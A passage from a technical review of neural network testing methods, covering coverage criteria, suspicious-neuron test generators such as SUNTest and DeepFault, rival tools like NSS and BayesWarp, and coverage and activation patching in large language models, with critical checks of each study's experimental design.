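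In the lamp network, the typical path for the answer "left" runs through $h_1$. On test C the path runs through $h_3$, so the similarity in the hidden layer is zero, which marks the test as unusual. Xie and colleagues call this kind of failure unknown logic. They also describe incorrect logic, where an input follows a path that is normal for the wrong class. Neuron Path Coverage is poorly suited to finding incorrect logic because it compares each test only with the typical paths of the class the network predicts. A handwritten four that follows the usual path of a nine falls into sections that correctly classified nines have probably covered already.

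The neurons on an input's path matter to the network's decision. When Xie and colleagues set all of them to zero, the answer changed on 96 to 100% of training images, depending on the network. Setting all the other neurons to zero changed it on at most 12.5%, although those neurons made up 59 to 87% of each layer on average. The neurons on a path can also substitute for one another. In one CIFAR-10 network, setting the most relevant fifth of each path to zero changed only 9% of answers, while setting the whole path to zero changed all of them.

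To test whether coverage responds to failures, Xie and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced 1 to 10% of them with failing inputs, keeping the suite's size constant. Both versions of Neuron Path Coverage generally rose with the share of failures, more steadily than IDC or the older criteria. The paper scales each criterion's changes to a common range, so its curves show how steadily coverage rose but not by how much.

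Xie and colleagues also measured how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. For suites of 500 inputs, this evenness had an average correlation of 0.87 with the structural version across four networks, compared with 0.53 for k-multisection coverage and 0.23 for IDC. Some of this correlation follows from the definition of the structural version, which sets separate requirements for each class. In a ten-class network, a suite that gets the same answer on every input can meet at most a tenth of them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the structural version finds faults.

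Not counting preparation on training data, measuring the structural version on 1,000 tests took 9 seconds to two minutes, compared with 1 to 13 seconds for IDC. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023), which includes Neuron Path Coverage in its review of criteria, found that using coverage to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient.

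### Covering causal links

The weights of a trained network already show which neurons can affect which others. Causality-aware coverage (CC) measures how fully a test suite reveals these effects. As Guo and colleagues describe it, CC infers a graph of causal links from the activations that the test suite produces, compares it with a reference graph, and examines which links the suite can falsify. CC uses statistical independence tests, which check whether one neuron's activation still helps to predict another's once certain other activations are known.

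In the lamp network, the link between $h_3$ and the left output appears in the data only if the test suite includes bright readings, because $h_3$ is always zero on dim ones. With only dim readings, the missing link happens to be the faulty one, but a sound link would also be missing if the tests had not exercised it.

Zhenlan Ji reports in *DL_CC*, the method's code repository, that CC outperformed earlier criteria with moderate overhead on varied ordinary inputs, adversarial inputs and inputs with backdoor triggers. Ji adds in a doctoral thesis, *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), that CC captures interactions between neurons that standard coverage overlooks. But a strong response to such inputs would not show that the covered links caused failures.

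### Important neurons and suspicious neurons

Gerasimou and colleagues call the neurons they select "high-risk" and argue that these neurons need thorough testing. They point out that ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, requires stricter coverage for components whose failure would be more dangerous. A fault in an important neuron could affect many decisions, but a neuron's importance doesn't measure how likely it is to be faulty. A network that classifies 99% of its inputs correctly relies on its important neurons for most of those correct answers.

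In the lamp network, with training readings spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each have an average relevance of about 0.13, while the faulty neuron, $h_3$, has about 0.0002. With $m=2$, DeepImportance would therefore select the two healthy neurons. Suppose each has a low and a high cluster, which gives four combinations. Test A covers high and low, test B covers low and high, and the reading (0.5, 0.4) covers low and low. No reading can make both neurons high, so these three tests reach the highest possible coverage. The network answers all three correctly, and $h_3$ is inactive in each.

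The result depends on which inputs the tester uses to calculate relevance. On the network's failures, $h_3$ has all the relevance in the hidden layer, so the same calculation on those inputs alone would rank it first. DeepImportance uses the whole training set, where correct answers usually far outnumber failures. CriticalFuzz, a 2024 tool in the survey by Guo and colleagues, has the same limitation because it treats a neuron as critical if it is highly active on a large share of the training data.

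A neuron can also be both important and suspicious, as DeepFault's top neurons seemed to be when researchers reversed their weights. DeepImportance's clustering works on any list of neurons, so a tester with known failures could apply it to suspicious neurons. Six of them with three clusters each would again give 729 requirements, but the list of neurons would depend on how good the fault localisation was.

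### Whether the list can be finished

IDC and Neuron Path Coverage count combinations or sections that at least one test has reached, so they have all three properties that Kim and colleagues require of a coverage criterion. CC also reports a percentage, but it uses statistical tests, whose results can change as data accumulate. Coverage can fall if a criterion drops a link when later tests weaken the evidence for it, and can depend on the order of the tests if the criterion keeps every link it has found.

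A finite list may still contain requirements that no test can meet. In the lamp network, the highest possible IDC for $h_1$ and $h_2$ is 75%. Neuron Path Coverage has a similar problem in small layers. With three neurons, the similarity between two paths can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1, so tests can reach at most five of the 200 sections. In a large network nobody knows the highest possible coverage, so a tester whose coverage has stopped at 60% cannot tell whether more tests could raise it.

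The percentage also depends on how the tester selected the neurons. For six neurons in LeNet-5, the same test images covered 12.5% of the combinations in the first convolutional layer and 37.0% in the first fully connected layer. Retraining can change which neurons are important and how their activations cluster, so the percentages for two versions of a network may be based on different requirements. Even 100% coverage for six neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5 would not measure how well the suite had tested the other 78.

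## Tests steered to suspicious neurons against tests steered by coverage

Experimenters have to run targeted and coverage-guided generators on the same networks with the same budget to find out whether aiming tests at suspicious neurons helps. Guo and colleagues did this when they introduced SUNTest, which changes images to activate suspicious neurons. Two other groups have compared SUNTest or DeepFault with coverage-guided tools and got more mixed results.

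### How SUNTest makes its inputs

SUNTest uses hit spectra, as DeepFault does, but sets a separate activation threshold for each neuron. It runs the training inputs through the network and divides each neuron's range of outputs into 1,000 equal intervals. The threshold is the average midpoint of the 100 intervals that contain the most outputs.

In the lamp network, with training readings spread evenly up to 0.8, the outputs of $h_3$ range from 0 to 0.1, and low values are the most common. The 100 intervals containing the most outputs cover 0 to 0.01, so the threshold is 0.005. $h_3$ exceeds this on 99.5% of the failing training readings, so SUNTest would rank it first. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss $h_3$ because its outputs never exceed 0.1.

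Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of threshold by reversing the weights of the top-ranked neurons. SUNTest's choice gave a lower error rate than DeepFault's in nearly every case, but the average difference was only 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points.

SUNTest counts failures on the training data because testers often have few test inputs, but a well-trained network produces few failures on its training data. Unlike DeepFault, SUNTest also pools the counts for all classes. Guo and colleagues consider separate counts promising, but building the spectra for a single type of failure took them up to two hours on one network.

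SUNTest selects the top 10% of neurons in the last hidden layer, which is 12 to 51 neurons in the networks they tested. It then takes an image that the network classifies correctly and applies one of ten operations. Four add noise or alter pixels, and six change the whole image by shifting, rotating, brightening or blurring it. If the network's answer changes, SUNTest records a failure. Otherwise it continues from the changed image only if that image has a higher fitness:

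$$F(x)=\sum_{k\in S}\phi(x,k)+\min_{y\in R}\Bigl\lvert\sum_{n\in N}\phi(x,n)-\sum_{n\in N}\phi(y,n)\Bigr\rvert$$

$S$ is a random 80% of the suspicious neurons, $N$ is the set of all neurons in the layer, and $R$ is the set of failing inputs found so far. The first term rewards activity in suspicious neurons, and the second rewards distance from earlier failures. As printed, though, the second term compares only total activation, so two inputs with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a distance of zero even though they activate different neurons.

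SUNTest adapts its choice of operation during the search. It ranks the operations by how often they have revealed a new type of failure and how often they have raised the fitness. It always accepts a move to a higher-ranked operation, and accepts a move $d$ places down with probability $0.9^d$. The preference for higher-ranked operations is mild, since even a move from first place to tenth is accepted 39% of the time.

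### Equal attempts, unequal time

Guo and colleagues tested SUNTest on eight image classifiers, two each for MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared it with three other test generators. DLFuzz and ADAPT change pixels to raise neuron coverage or similar criteria, while RobOT looks for small changes that increase the network's loss. Each generator started from 200 correctly classified images (seeds) per network and changed each seed over five rounds, so it could find at most 1,000 failures per network. The table gives averages over six ways of choosing the seeds.

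| Generator | Failures per network | Failure types, six ten-class networks | Failure types, two CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUNTest | 771 | 77 | 438 |
| DLFuzz | 671 | 64 | 359 |
| ADAPT | 461 | 48 | 284 |
| RobOT | 654 | 48 | 199 |

A failure type is a pair of classes, the correct one and the one the network predicted, such as a 3 classified as a 5. Ten classes allow 90 types, and 100 classes allow 9,900. Across eight networks, SUNTest found on average 29.2 more types than DLFuzz, 60.4 more than ADAPT and 80.9 more than RobOT. Much of this lead comes from the two CIFAR-100 networks, and on the ten-class networks it was between 13 and 29 types. DLFuzz did better than SUNTest on one network, a CIFAR-10 classifier.

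Counting types is fairer than counting failures, because a single seed can produce five failures. But several types can share one cause. For example, one badly trained neuron might make a network confuse a 3 with both a 5 and an 8, which would count as two types. Clustering the failing images, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did, would have come closer to counting causes.

The generators had the same number of attempts but took very different amounts of time. SUNTest needed 9 to 14 minutes per network to generate inputs, after 31 to 167 minutes to build the hit spectra. ADAPT finished in under three minutes on every network and RobOT in under six. Including localisation, SUNTest took between 36 and 178 times as long as ADAPT. DLFuzz was the slowest, at 42 minutes to 16 hours. A tester needs to locate the neurons only once per network, so that time matters less over many runs. The experiment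 does not show which generator would find the most failures in a fixed time, such as an hour.

SUNTest's developers ran this comparison themselves. They chose SUNTest's formula and share of neurons for these networks after seeing the results of the weight reversals, but used standard settings for the rival methods.

### Whether the changed images kept their labels

Guo and colleagues do not report having people check the usual assumption that a changed image has the same correct answer as its seed image. This assumption is riskier for SUNTest than for its rivals, because SUNTest changes whole images while the others make small changes to pixels.

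The Fréchet inception distance measures how far generated images are from real ones, using features extracted by an image network. SUNTest's distances were between 53 and 70 on the four image collections, compared with under 5 for DLFuzz and ADAPT and 11 to 46 for RobOT. Guo and colleagues consider this acceptable because rotating or brightening an image increases its distance from the original without necessarily changing what it shows. SUNTest also had the highest Inception Score, which is higher when images are varied and each shows a clear object, although a 3 that had been changed into a clear 8 would also score well.

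*Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* reports that a slight blur made a CIFAR-10 network misclassify 66% of images, because blurring destroys much of the content of such small images. Some of the failures SUNTest finds may therefore come from images that a person could not classify either.

The coverage figures also suggest that SUNTest's inputs are unusual. On one CIFAR-10 network they had an NLC of 18,667, while the rivals' inputs had between 7 and 21. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of diversity, but NLC grows with the square of the activations, so activations about 30 times as spread out could explain the gap. Several of SUNTest's inputs were also above the upper limit of distance-based surprise coverage.

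### Retraining on the new inputs

Guo and colleagues added the inputs each generator produced to the original training data and trained the networks for five more passes. They then measured accuracy on mixtures of unused test images and adversarial inputs. Accuracy rose by an average of 13.1 percentage points with SUNTest, 11.6 with DLFuzz, 9.8 with RobOT and 8.7 with ADAPT.

SUNTest did best on six of the eight networks when all the inputs were adversarial, but on only three when 20% were adversarial. None of these comparisons used only ordinary images, so they do not show whether SUNTest improves accuracy in normal use.

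The generators also supplied different numbers of inputs. On one MNIST network, SUNTest produced 628 failing inputs on average and ADAPT produced 70, yet accuracy rose by similar amounts, 22.0 points with SUNTest and 20.7 with ADAPT. Most of the gain on that network may have come from the further training itself. A control trained for five more passes without new inputs would have shown whether it did.

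### How much the suspicious neurons contributed

SUNTest differs from the methods it was compared with in several ways, so its better results do not show that suspicious neurons are good targets. Guo and colleagues therefore changed one part of SUNTest at a time and repeated the tests. The table gives the average gain in accuracy after retraining.

| Version of SUNTest | Gain in accuracy (points) |
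|---|---|
| Complete | 13.06 |
| Without the diversity term | 12.78 |
| Without the suspicious-neuron term | 12.74 |
| Random choice of operations | 12.32 |
| Random neurons instead of suspicious ones | 11.45 |

When Guo and colleagues replaced the suspicious neurons with random ones, SUNTest found significantly fewer failures on all eight networks, and retraining helped less. This is the best evidence that the ranking matters. However, random neurons did worse than no neurons at all. When they removed the suspicious-neuron term and kept only the diversity term, the gain fell by just 0.32 points. Trying to activate random neurons apparently misdirects the search, so the comparison with random neurons exaggerates what the suspicious ones contribute. The suspicious-neuron term did more to vary the failures, and SUNTest found clearly more failure types with it on six of the eight networks.

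Even when SUNTest targeted random neurons instead of suspicious ones, its gain was about the same as DLFuzz's and larger than ADAPT's and RobOT's. At least half of SUNTest's lead over ADAPT and RobOT therefore came from something other than locating suspicious neurons, most likely its wider range of operations. Like DeepFault's experiments, SUNTest's did not compare suspicious neurons with equally influential neurons that are not suspicious.

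### Choosing inputs instead of making them

MOON (Guo and colleagues, 2023) helps testers choose which unlabelled inputs to label first. It searches for a set of inputs that strongly activate suspicious neurons and differ from one another in the neuron behaviour they cause. The evolutionary search starts with 100 candidate sets and improves them over 50 rounds.

DeepGini is much simpler. It picks the inputs about which the network is least certain. If $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $i$, an input's score is

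$$1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

An input that the network splits evenly between two classes scores 0.5, and an input that it gives 99% for one class and 1% for another scores 0.02.

In the SUNTest experiments, Guo and colleagues used both methods to choose seeds. The table gives averages over the eight networks.

| Seeds chosen by | DLFuzz, failures | DLFuzz, types | SUNTest, failures | SUNTest, types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
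| Random choice | 593 | 123 | 751 | 166 |
| DeepGini | 944 | 156 | 814 | 172 |
| MOON | 664 | 156 | 766 | 174 |

DLFuzz, which is guided by coverage, found more failures with the uncertain seeds chosen by DeepGini than SUNTest did with any seeds. Choosing uncertain seeds gained DLFuzz 351 failures, while switching from DLFuzz to SUNTest with random seeds gained only 158. This is probably because a small change is enough to alter an answer the network is unsure of. If so, many of these failures may have little in common beyond that uncertainty. With the same seeds, SUNTest still found more types of failure than DLFuzz.

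MOON did as well as DeepGini on failure types with DLFuzz and slightly better with SUNTest. Every seed was an image that the network had classified correctly, so the comparison did not test MOON's original task of helping testers find misclassified images when they label new data.

*Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* presents NSS, a method for choosing which unlabelled inputs to label first. NSS alters each input slightly, for example by rotating it, and measures how much each neuron's activation changes. It keeps the 10% of neurons that change most overall and adds up their changes for each input. If two such neurons change by 0.1 and 0.2 on one input and by 0.1 and 0.05 on another, the inputs score 0.3 and 0.15, and the tester labels the first one sooner. NSS doesn't need known failures, so it finds sensitive neurons rather than suspicious ones.

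The experiments covered eight combinations of network and image dataset. The candidate inputs were test images that the researchers had shifted, rotated, blurred or similarly altered. The table shows how many of the selected inputs the network misclassified when each method chose 5% of the candidates. The last column gives a score for how quickly each method covered the available failure types as the selection grew to 20%, where higher is better.

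| Method | Misclassified | Failure-type score |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | 74% | 86 |
| DeepGini | 56% | 80 |
| k-multisection coverage | 27% | 67 |
| Neuron Path Coverage | 26% | 59 |
| Neuron coverage | 25% | 57 |
| Random choice | 25% | 74 |

Selecting tests by coverage found hardly more failures than random choice and covered fewer failure types. NSS did best on both measures, except on one SVHN network, where DeepGini was half a point ahead in finding failures. Every method was given the same number of labels, since labelling is usually the main cost. NSS took about ten seconds, while selection by k-multisection coverage generally took several hours.

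NSS alters images that the researchers had already altered in the same ways, so it might merely detect one kind of alteration. The researchers checked this on a CIFAR-10 network by giving every candidate image the same alteration. With brightened images, 65% of the inputs that NSS selected were failures, compared with 27% of those chosen at random. With blurred images, the gap was smaller, 81% to 66%.

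These results support looking inside the network when choosing tests, but not concentrating on a few neurons. NSS generally found more failures when it used a larger share of the neurons. Restricting it to the most sensitive 10% saves time but loses some accuracy. The developers of NSS ran the comparison and did not include MOON or any other method based on suspicious neurons.

### An independent comparison with DeepFault

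In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four generators developed by other groups, including DeepFault and the coverage-guided DeepHunter. They ran each tool with its default settings on ten sets of 100 correctly classified images from each image collection. They measured visible change with LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts. A higher value means a more noticeable change.

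| Images | Generator | Seeds with at least one failure | Generated inputs that failed | Visible change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepFault | 1% | 1% | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| MNIST | DeepHunter | 71% | 38% | 0.45 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFault | 90% | 90% | 0.61 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72% | 6% | 0.23 | 46 |
| ImageNet | DeepFault | 43% | 43% | 0.44 | 743 |
| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34% | 2% | 0.22 | 1,080 |

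DeepFault found failures from more seeds than the coverage-steered tool on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but from almost none on MNIST. On each dataset, the tool that changed the images more visibly did better. DeepFault probably did poorly on MNIST because its default settings barely changed the images. In its developers' own experiments, small MNIST networks had failed on most of the inputs it generated. These comparisons are weak evidence about the choice of neurons, because nobody matched the size of the changes between the tools.

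DeepHunter also apparently made more attempts, generating many inputs from each seed, few of which failed. DeepFault's two failure rates are identical, which is consistent with generating one input per seed. A tester who has to inspect every generated input would prefer DeepFault on CIFAR-10. If only the failing inputs need inspection, DeepHunter's unsuccessful attempts used computing time but require little human effort.

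Mzoughi and colleagues measured diversity by how much the changes varied in size, and DeepHunter's changes varied more on all three collections. This is a weak measure, since two changes of the same size can cause different failures. Mzoughi and colleagues did not count the types or causes of failure.

Their results also show why failure rates mean little unless the inputs are checked for validity. SinVAD, which generates images with a neural network, had a failure rate of 100% on ImageNet, but its inputs were invalid and included plain black images. LPIPS was enough to detect this extreme case, but not to determine whether a person would still give DeepFault's changed CIFAR-10 images their original labels.

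### SUNTest with a larger budget

In *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, Duan, Che and Yang (2026) compared their own generator, BayesWarp, with SUNTest and ADAPT. They had no obvious stake in whether SUNTest or ADAPT did better. Every generator received the same 100 seeds per dataset and 10,000 changes per seed, far more than the five Guo and colleagues allowed.

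They also ran NSGen, which selects neurons differently. Huang, Sun and colleagues explain in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* that NSGen identifies the neurons that most influence the network's answer and describes in words what each one detects, such as stripes or a bird's crest. It then favours changed images whose descriptions differ most from those of the original. In their own tests, NSGen found 21 to 61% more failures than the best of 12 coverage-guided criteria.

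The table gives the number of failures Duan and colleagues found, rounded down, with the seconds per failure in brackets. The table has gaps because they ran the older tools only on the datasets those tools were designed for. The BayesWarp figures are for the version that did best on most networks.

| Network | ADAPT | SUNTest | NSGen | BayesWarp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 1,818 (0.52) | 1,285 (1.10) | – | 3,190 (0.29) |
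| LeNet-5, MNIST | 1,544 (0.39) | 1,648 (0.86) | – | 3,828 (0.25) |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | – | 2,092 (0.66) | 4,123 (0.83) | 4,752 (0.31) |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | – | 1,981 (0.86) | 4,088 (1.09) | 5,264 (0.32) |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 3,937 (2.07) | – | 4,633 (2.16) | 5,754 (1.77) |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2,842 (2.21) | – | 4,392 (1.87) | 5,604 (1.97) |

SUNTest found 29% fewer failures than coverage-guided ADAPT on LeNet-4 and 7% more on LeNet-5. It took about twice as long per failure on both. In Guo and colleagues' tests on LeNet-5, SUNTest had found more than three times as many failures as ADAPT. The results probably differ because rotating or blurring a whole image often succeeds within five attempts, while small changes to pixels need more steps. If so, SUNTest's original lead depended partly on the small number of attempts allowed.

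The raw totals can again include many failures with one cause. All of ADAPT's MNIST failures came from 21 to 24% of the seeds. The definition of a failure was also loose, because any change in the network's answer counted. Duan and colleagues later compared each failing image with its seed using CLIP, a network that represents the content of images. For both SUNTest and ADAPT, about a quarter of the failing inputs had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 7% for BayesWarp. This supports the doubts about SUNTest's labels, although low similarity does not prove that a label changed.

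### A rival that targets the image

BayesWarp does not look for suspicious neurons or try to raise coverage. It first finds the areas of an image that most affect the network's answer, then changes only those areas. For each possible wrong class, it searches for a change that makes that class more probable and the original class less so. If $t$ and $o$ are the two probabilities, the search maximises

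$$\lambda t-(1-\lambda)o, \qquad \lambda=\frac{t}{t+o}$$

The search maximises the probability of the new class minus that of the original class. Duan and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as a weight that gradually shifts the emphasis from suppressing the original class to promoting the new one, but substituting it into the objective gives $(t^2-o^2)/(t+o)$, which simplifies to $t-o$.

BayesWarp uses Bayesian optimisation to avoid trying every change. It fits a statistical model to the changes it has tried, and the model predicts the score of an untried change and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. At each step, BayesWarp samples 32 possible changes and tries the one with the highest sum of predicted score and uncertainty. It includes uncertainty so that the search does not keep returning to the same kind of failure.

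BayesWarp found more failures than every rival on all six networks, with lower neuron coverage than any of them. It also reached more distinct wrong classes than SUNTest. When Duan and colleagues retrained the networks on 1,000 failing inputs from each generator, BayesWarp's inputs improved test accuracy the most. This comparison is fairer than the one for SUNTest because each generator supplied the same number of inputs.

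Targeting helped BayesWarp, but the method targeted parts of the image rather than neurons. When it could change the whole image, it found 40 to 53% fewer failures, and the failing images were less similar to their seeds. The other ablation, which replaced the Bayesian search with random changes, is harder to trust. The number of failures fell to 5% of the original figure on all six networks, to the last printed digit (for example, from 5,754.1 to 287.7). Separate experiments would hardly ever produce the same ratio six times, so this ablation should be repeated.

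BayesWarp's developers ran these tests, and the evidence here includes no independent comparison. Their results still show that a generator can do well without identifying the faulty neurons, although it then provides no hypothesis about where to repair the network.

### Steering tests by interventions or repairs

SUNTest and DeepFault choose their neurons by counting activations. None of the comparisons tested a generator steered by a ranking from CARE's interventions or Arachne's trial repairs. Guo and colleagues mention two related tools, MODE and NeuronFair. MODE compares activity on correctly and wrongly classified inputs and uses the result to choose inputs for retraining. NeuronFair identifies neurons responsible for biased decisions and uses their outputs to guide the search for such decisions.

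Computing time should not be the main obstacle. CARE ranked the neurons of VGG13 in 43 seconds in an earlier experiment, while SUNTest took 82 to 167 minutes to build hit spectra for its VGG networks. The hardware and number of inputs differed, but SUNTest examines only one layer, where a few hundred interventions would be enough.

It is harder to decide what the tests should do with a neuron that an intervention has singled out. In the lamp network, CARE ranks the healthy $h_2$ first when the imposed value is zero. A generator that raised $h_2$ as far as possible would turn the left lamp off and the right lamp fully on, an input that the network always answers correctly. The ranking would have to reflect whether an intervention removes failures, and the generator would have to push the neuron in the direction that causes them.

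An experiment could test this by running SUNTest's generator with the same seeds, operations and running time, changing only the source of the neuron ranking. It would compare hit spectra, interventions, trial repairs and equally influential neurons. On networks with planted damage, it could also check whether the ranking that is best for finding failures is the one that locates the damaged weights.

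## What changes in large language models

Most experiments on coverage and fault localisation have used image classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. A large language model instead writes free text by repeatedly predicting one token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the text. Nearly all such models are transformers. In each layer, attention heads combine information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

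In large language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in the feed-forward layers. The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has about 350,000 of these neurons, each with a separate activation for every token, while the digit classifier LeNet-5 has 268 neurons. Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, give two reasons why faults are harder to locate at this size: with so many parameters, targeted changes take a lot of computation, and the model spreads what it represents over many components, so no single one is clearly at fault.

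Free text also makes failures harder to count. A hit spectrum requires every run to be either right or wrong, but a long answer may contain one false statement among many true ones. The tester must decide how to judge the whole answer and at which token to read the activations.

### Coverage tracks variety better than errors

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on three kinds of transformer. Encoder models such as BERT turn a text into a representation, typically for classification. Decoder models such as Llama 2 generate text, and T5 combines an encoder with a decoder. Ren and colleagues counted the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts as neurons, and averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. Averaging keeps the computation manageable but can hide a brief response. For example, a neuron with an activation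 of 2 on one token and 0 on the other 19 averages only 0.1.

One experiment tested whether errors affect coverage, using 5,000 correctly classified texts and two altered versions of each, made by changing letters or words. The model's answer stayed the same for one version and became wrong for the other. Adding either set of altered texts to the originals doubles the size of the test suite, so any difference in coverage between the two enlarged suites should come from the errors. Early experiments on image networks lacked this control.

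Changes that caused errors raised coverage only slightly more than harmless changes did. Ren and colleagues put the additional coverage at 0.32%, though their table of results implies slightly less. Averaged over 33 configurations (three architectures and 11 settings of the criteria), harmless changes raised coverage by 4.6 percentage points and changes that caused errors raised it by 4.8. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 configurations, so errors do affect coverage, but far too little to help a tester recognise them.

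Coverage was better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two suites made by repeatedly altering a small subset of them, one of equal size and one larger. If coverage reflects variety, the different texts should have the highest coverage and the smaller altered suite the lowest. This held in 26 of 33 configurations, and in 44 of 55 when translation and summarisation were included (the paper gives the total as 56).

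A second experiment compared 2,500 texts of one class, 5,000 texts of the same class, and 5,000 texts split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. Most of the exceptions in the two experiments involved NLC, the covariance measure that can fall when tests are added, or neuron coverage at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, for example, the original texts already covered every neuron in BERT.

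These contrasts were large enough for simpler checks to detect. A tester with labelled texts can count the classes, and a search for near-duplicates would identify the repetitive suite. Coverage may also detect smaller differences, because it generally rose when Ren and colleagues increased the variety gradually in one setting for each type of task. In image networks, suites with more varied images revealed more distinct faults. If the same is true of text, coverage could indirectly help testers find faults, but this experiment did not count them.

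### Using coverage to guide changes to text

DeepFault adds a small amount to each pixel of an image, but words can't be changed by such small amounts. Ren and colleagues therefore replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. From 1,000 texts, they generated 10,000 altered ones and counted how many changed the model's answer. The guided versions kept an altered text for further changes if it raised coverage.

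| Guidance | Altered texts that changed the answer | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 |

The three criteria together raised the success rate by 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% to 20.45%. Neuron coverage alone raised it by only 0.15 points. On translation and summarisation, the altered texts lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, by 7.11% without guidance and by 10.65% with all three criteria. Guidance added more than two hours of computing time on these tasks.

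Coverage may not explain all of this gain. The unguided version apparently altered only the original texts, while the guided versions could alter a text several times. Combining the criteria also keeps more texts for further changes, since a rise in any one criterion is enough. Repeated changes are more likely to alter the answer, but also the meaning of the text, in which case the new answer may be correct. A version that kept the same number of altered texts at random would separate the effect of coverage from that of repeated changes.

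### Replacing neurons with safety-related directions

Safety testers want to know whether a model will produce harmful content when asked. Most neurons have little to do with this, so *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage of a few directions along which the model's internal activations vary most across harmful requests.

A direction combines many neurons, which helps when a feature is spread over several of them. Suppose a model represents feature A by the activations (4, 3) of two neurons and feature B by (−3, 4). When both features are present, the activations add up to (1, 7). With a threshold of 2, the first neuron is active for A alone but inactive when B is also present. The direction (0.8, 0.6) detects A in both cases, because multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives 5 each time.

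RACC finds its directions from a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts. It records the activations $h(x)$ that each prompt $x$ produces in a middle layer, subtracts their average $\mu_0$, and uses principal component analysis to find the 64 directions $v_j$ along which the prompts differ most. The score of a new prompt on direction $j$ is

$$f_j(x)=v_j^{\mathsf T}\,(h(x)-\mu_0)$$

RACC repeats this for layers 15 to 18 of 32 and averages the resulting coverage. Three of its six criteria treat the directions separately. One counts the directions that some prompt drives above a threshold, another counts those that rank among a prompt's top two, and the third counts the sections of each direction's range that prompts reach. The other three criteria cover combinations, including pairs of directions that are active together. 64 directions form only 2,016 pairs.

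The threshold criterion, as printed, is flawed because it depends on the sign of $v_j$, which principal component analysis does not determine. The directions $v_j$ and $-v_j$ are equally valid, but a prompt that scores 7 on $v_j$ scores −7 on $-v_j$, and only the first score exceeds the threshold of 5.

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three chat models with about seven billion parameters each, using two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. They added different kinds of prompt to a basic suite and compared RACC with five neuron-based criteria. The table gives the average change in coverage. The last row uses prompts that had produced a harmful answer.

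| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Reworded copies | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful harmful prompts | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised RACC coverage very little, but they raised the neuron criteria more than any other prompts did. That rise is reasonable for a general measure, because harmless prompts on new subjects exercise other parts of the model, but it makes the neuron criteria a poor guide to safety tests. Wei and colleagues used coverage to select half the batches from a pool in which half the prompts were redundant or harmless. On SorryBench, the useful share of the selection was 70% with RACC and 25% with the neuron criteria, whereas random selection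 would give about 50%.

RACC was less successful at keeping coverage steady when prompts were reworded, especially on ORBench, where reworded prompts raised coverage more than half as much as new harmful prompts did. Some of its criteria also had little or no room to rise in the Qwen model, where the basic suite already covered 99 to 100% of the single directions and of the pairs.

The calibration set determines what RACC can detect. When the test prompts came from categories of harm absent from the calibration set, coverage was 25% lower than when the categories matched. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions have a specific meaning. It also means that if testers overlook a type of harm during calibration, testing for it later will add little coverage. Refusing a harmless request is a failure too, but RACC gives testers little reason to include such requests.

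### Activation patching

RACC's directions show what a prompt has in common with harmful requests, but finding which part of a model produces an answer requires an intervention. One such intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. The copied value comes from a real run, unlike the fixed values in CARE, but combining it with the rest of another run can still produce a state that no input would produce.

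*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, illustrates a version called causal tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens that spell "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then reruns the noisy prompt but restores the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, those activations carried the information. The strength of the effect is

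$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

A restored probability of 0.462 would therefore give an effect of 0.5. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the information is during the run.

The example works because the answer is a single token. For longer answers, *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (Zhu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the patch for each new token. The method runs two models on the same text, copies the chosen activations from one to the other, adds the token the patched model predicts, and runs both again on the longer text.

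### Neurons behind inflated benchmark scores

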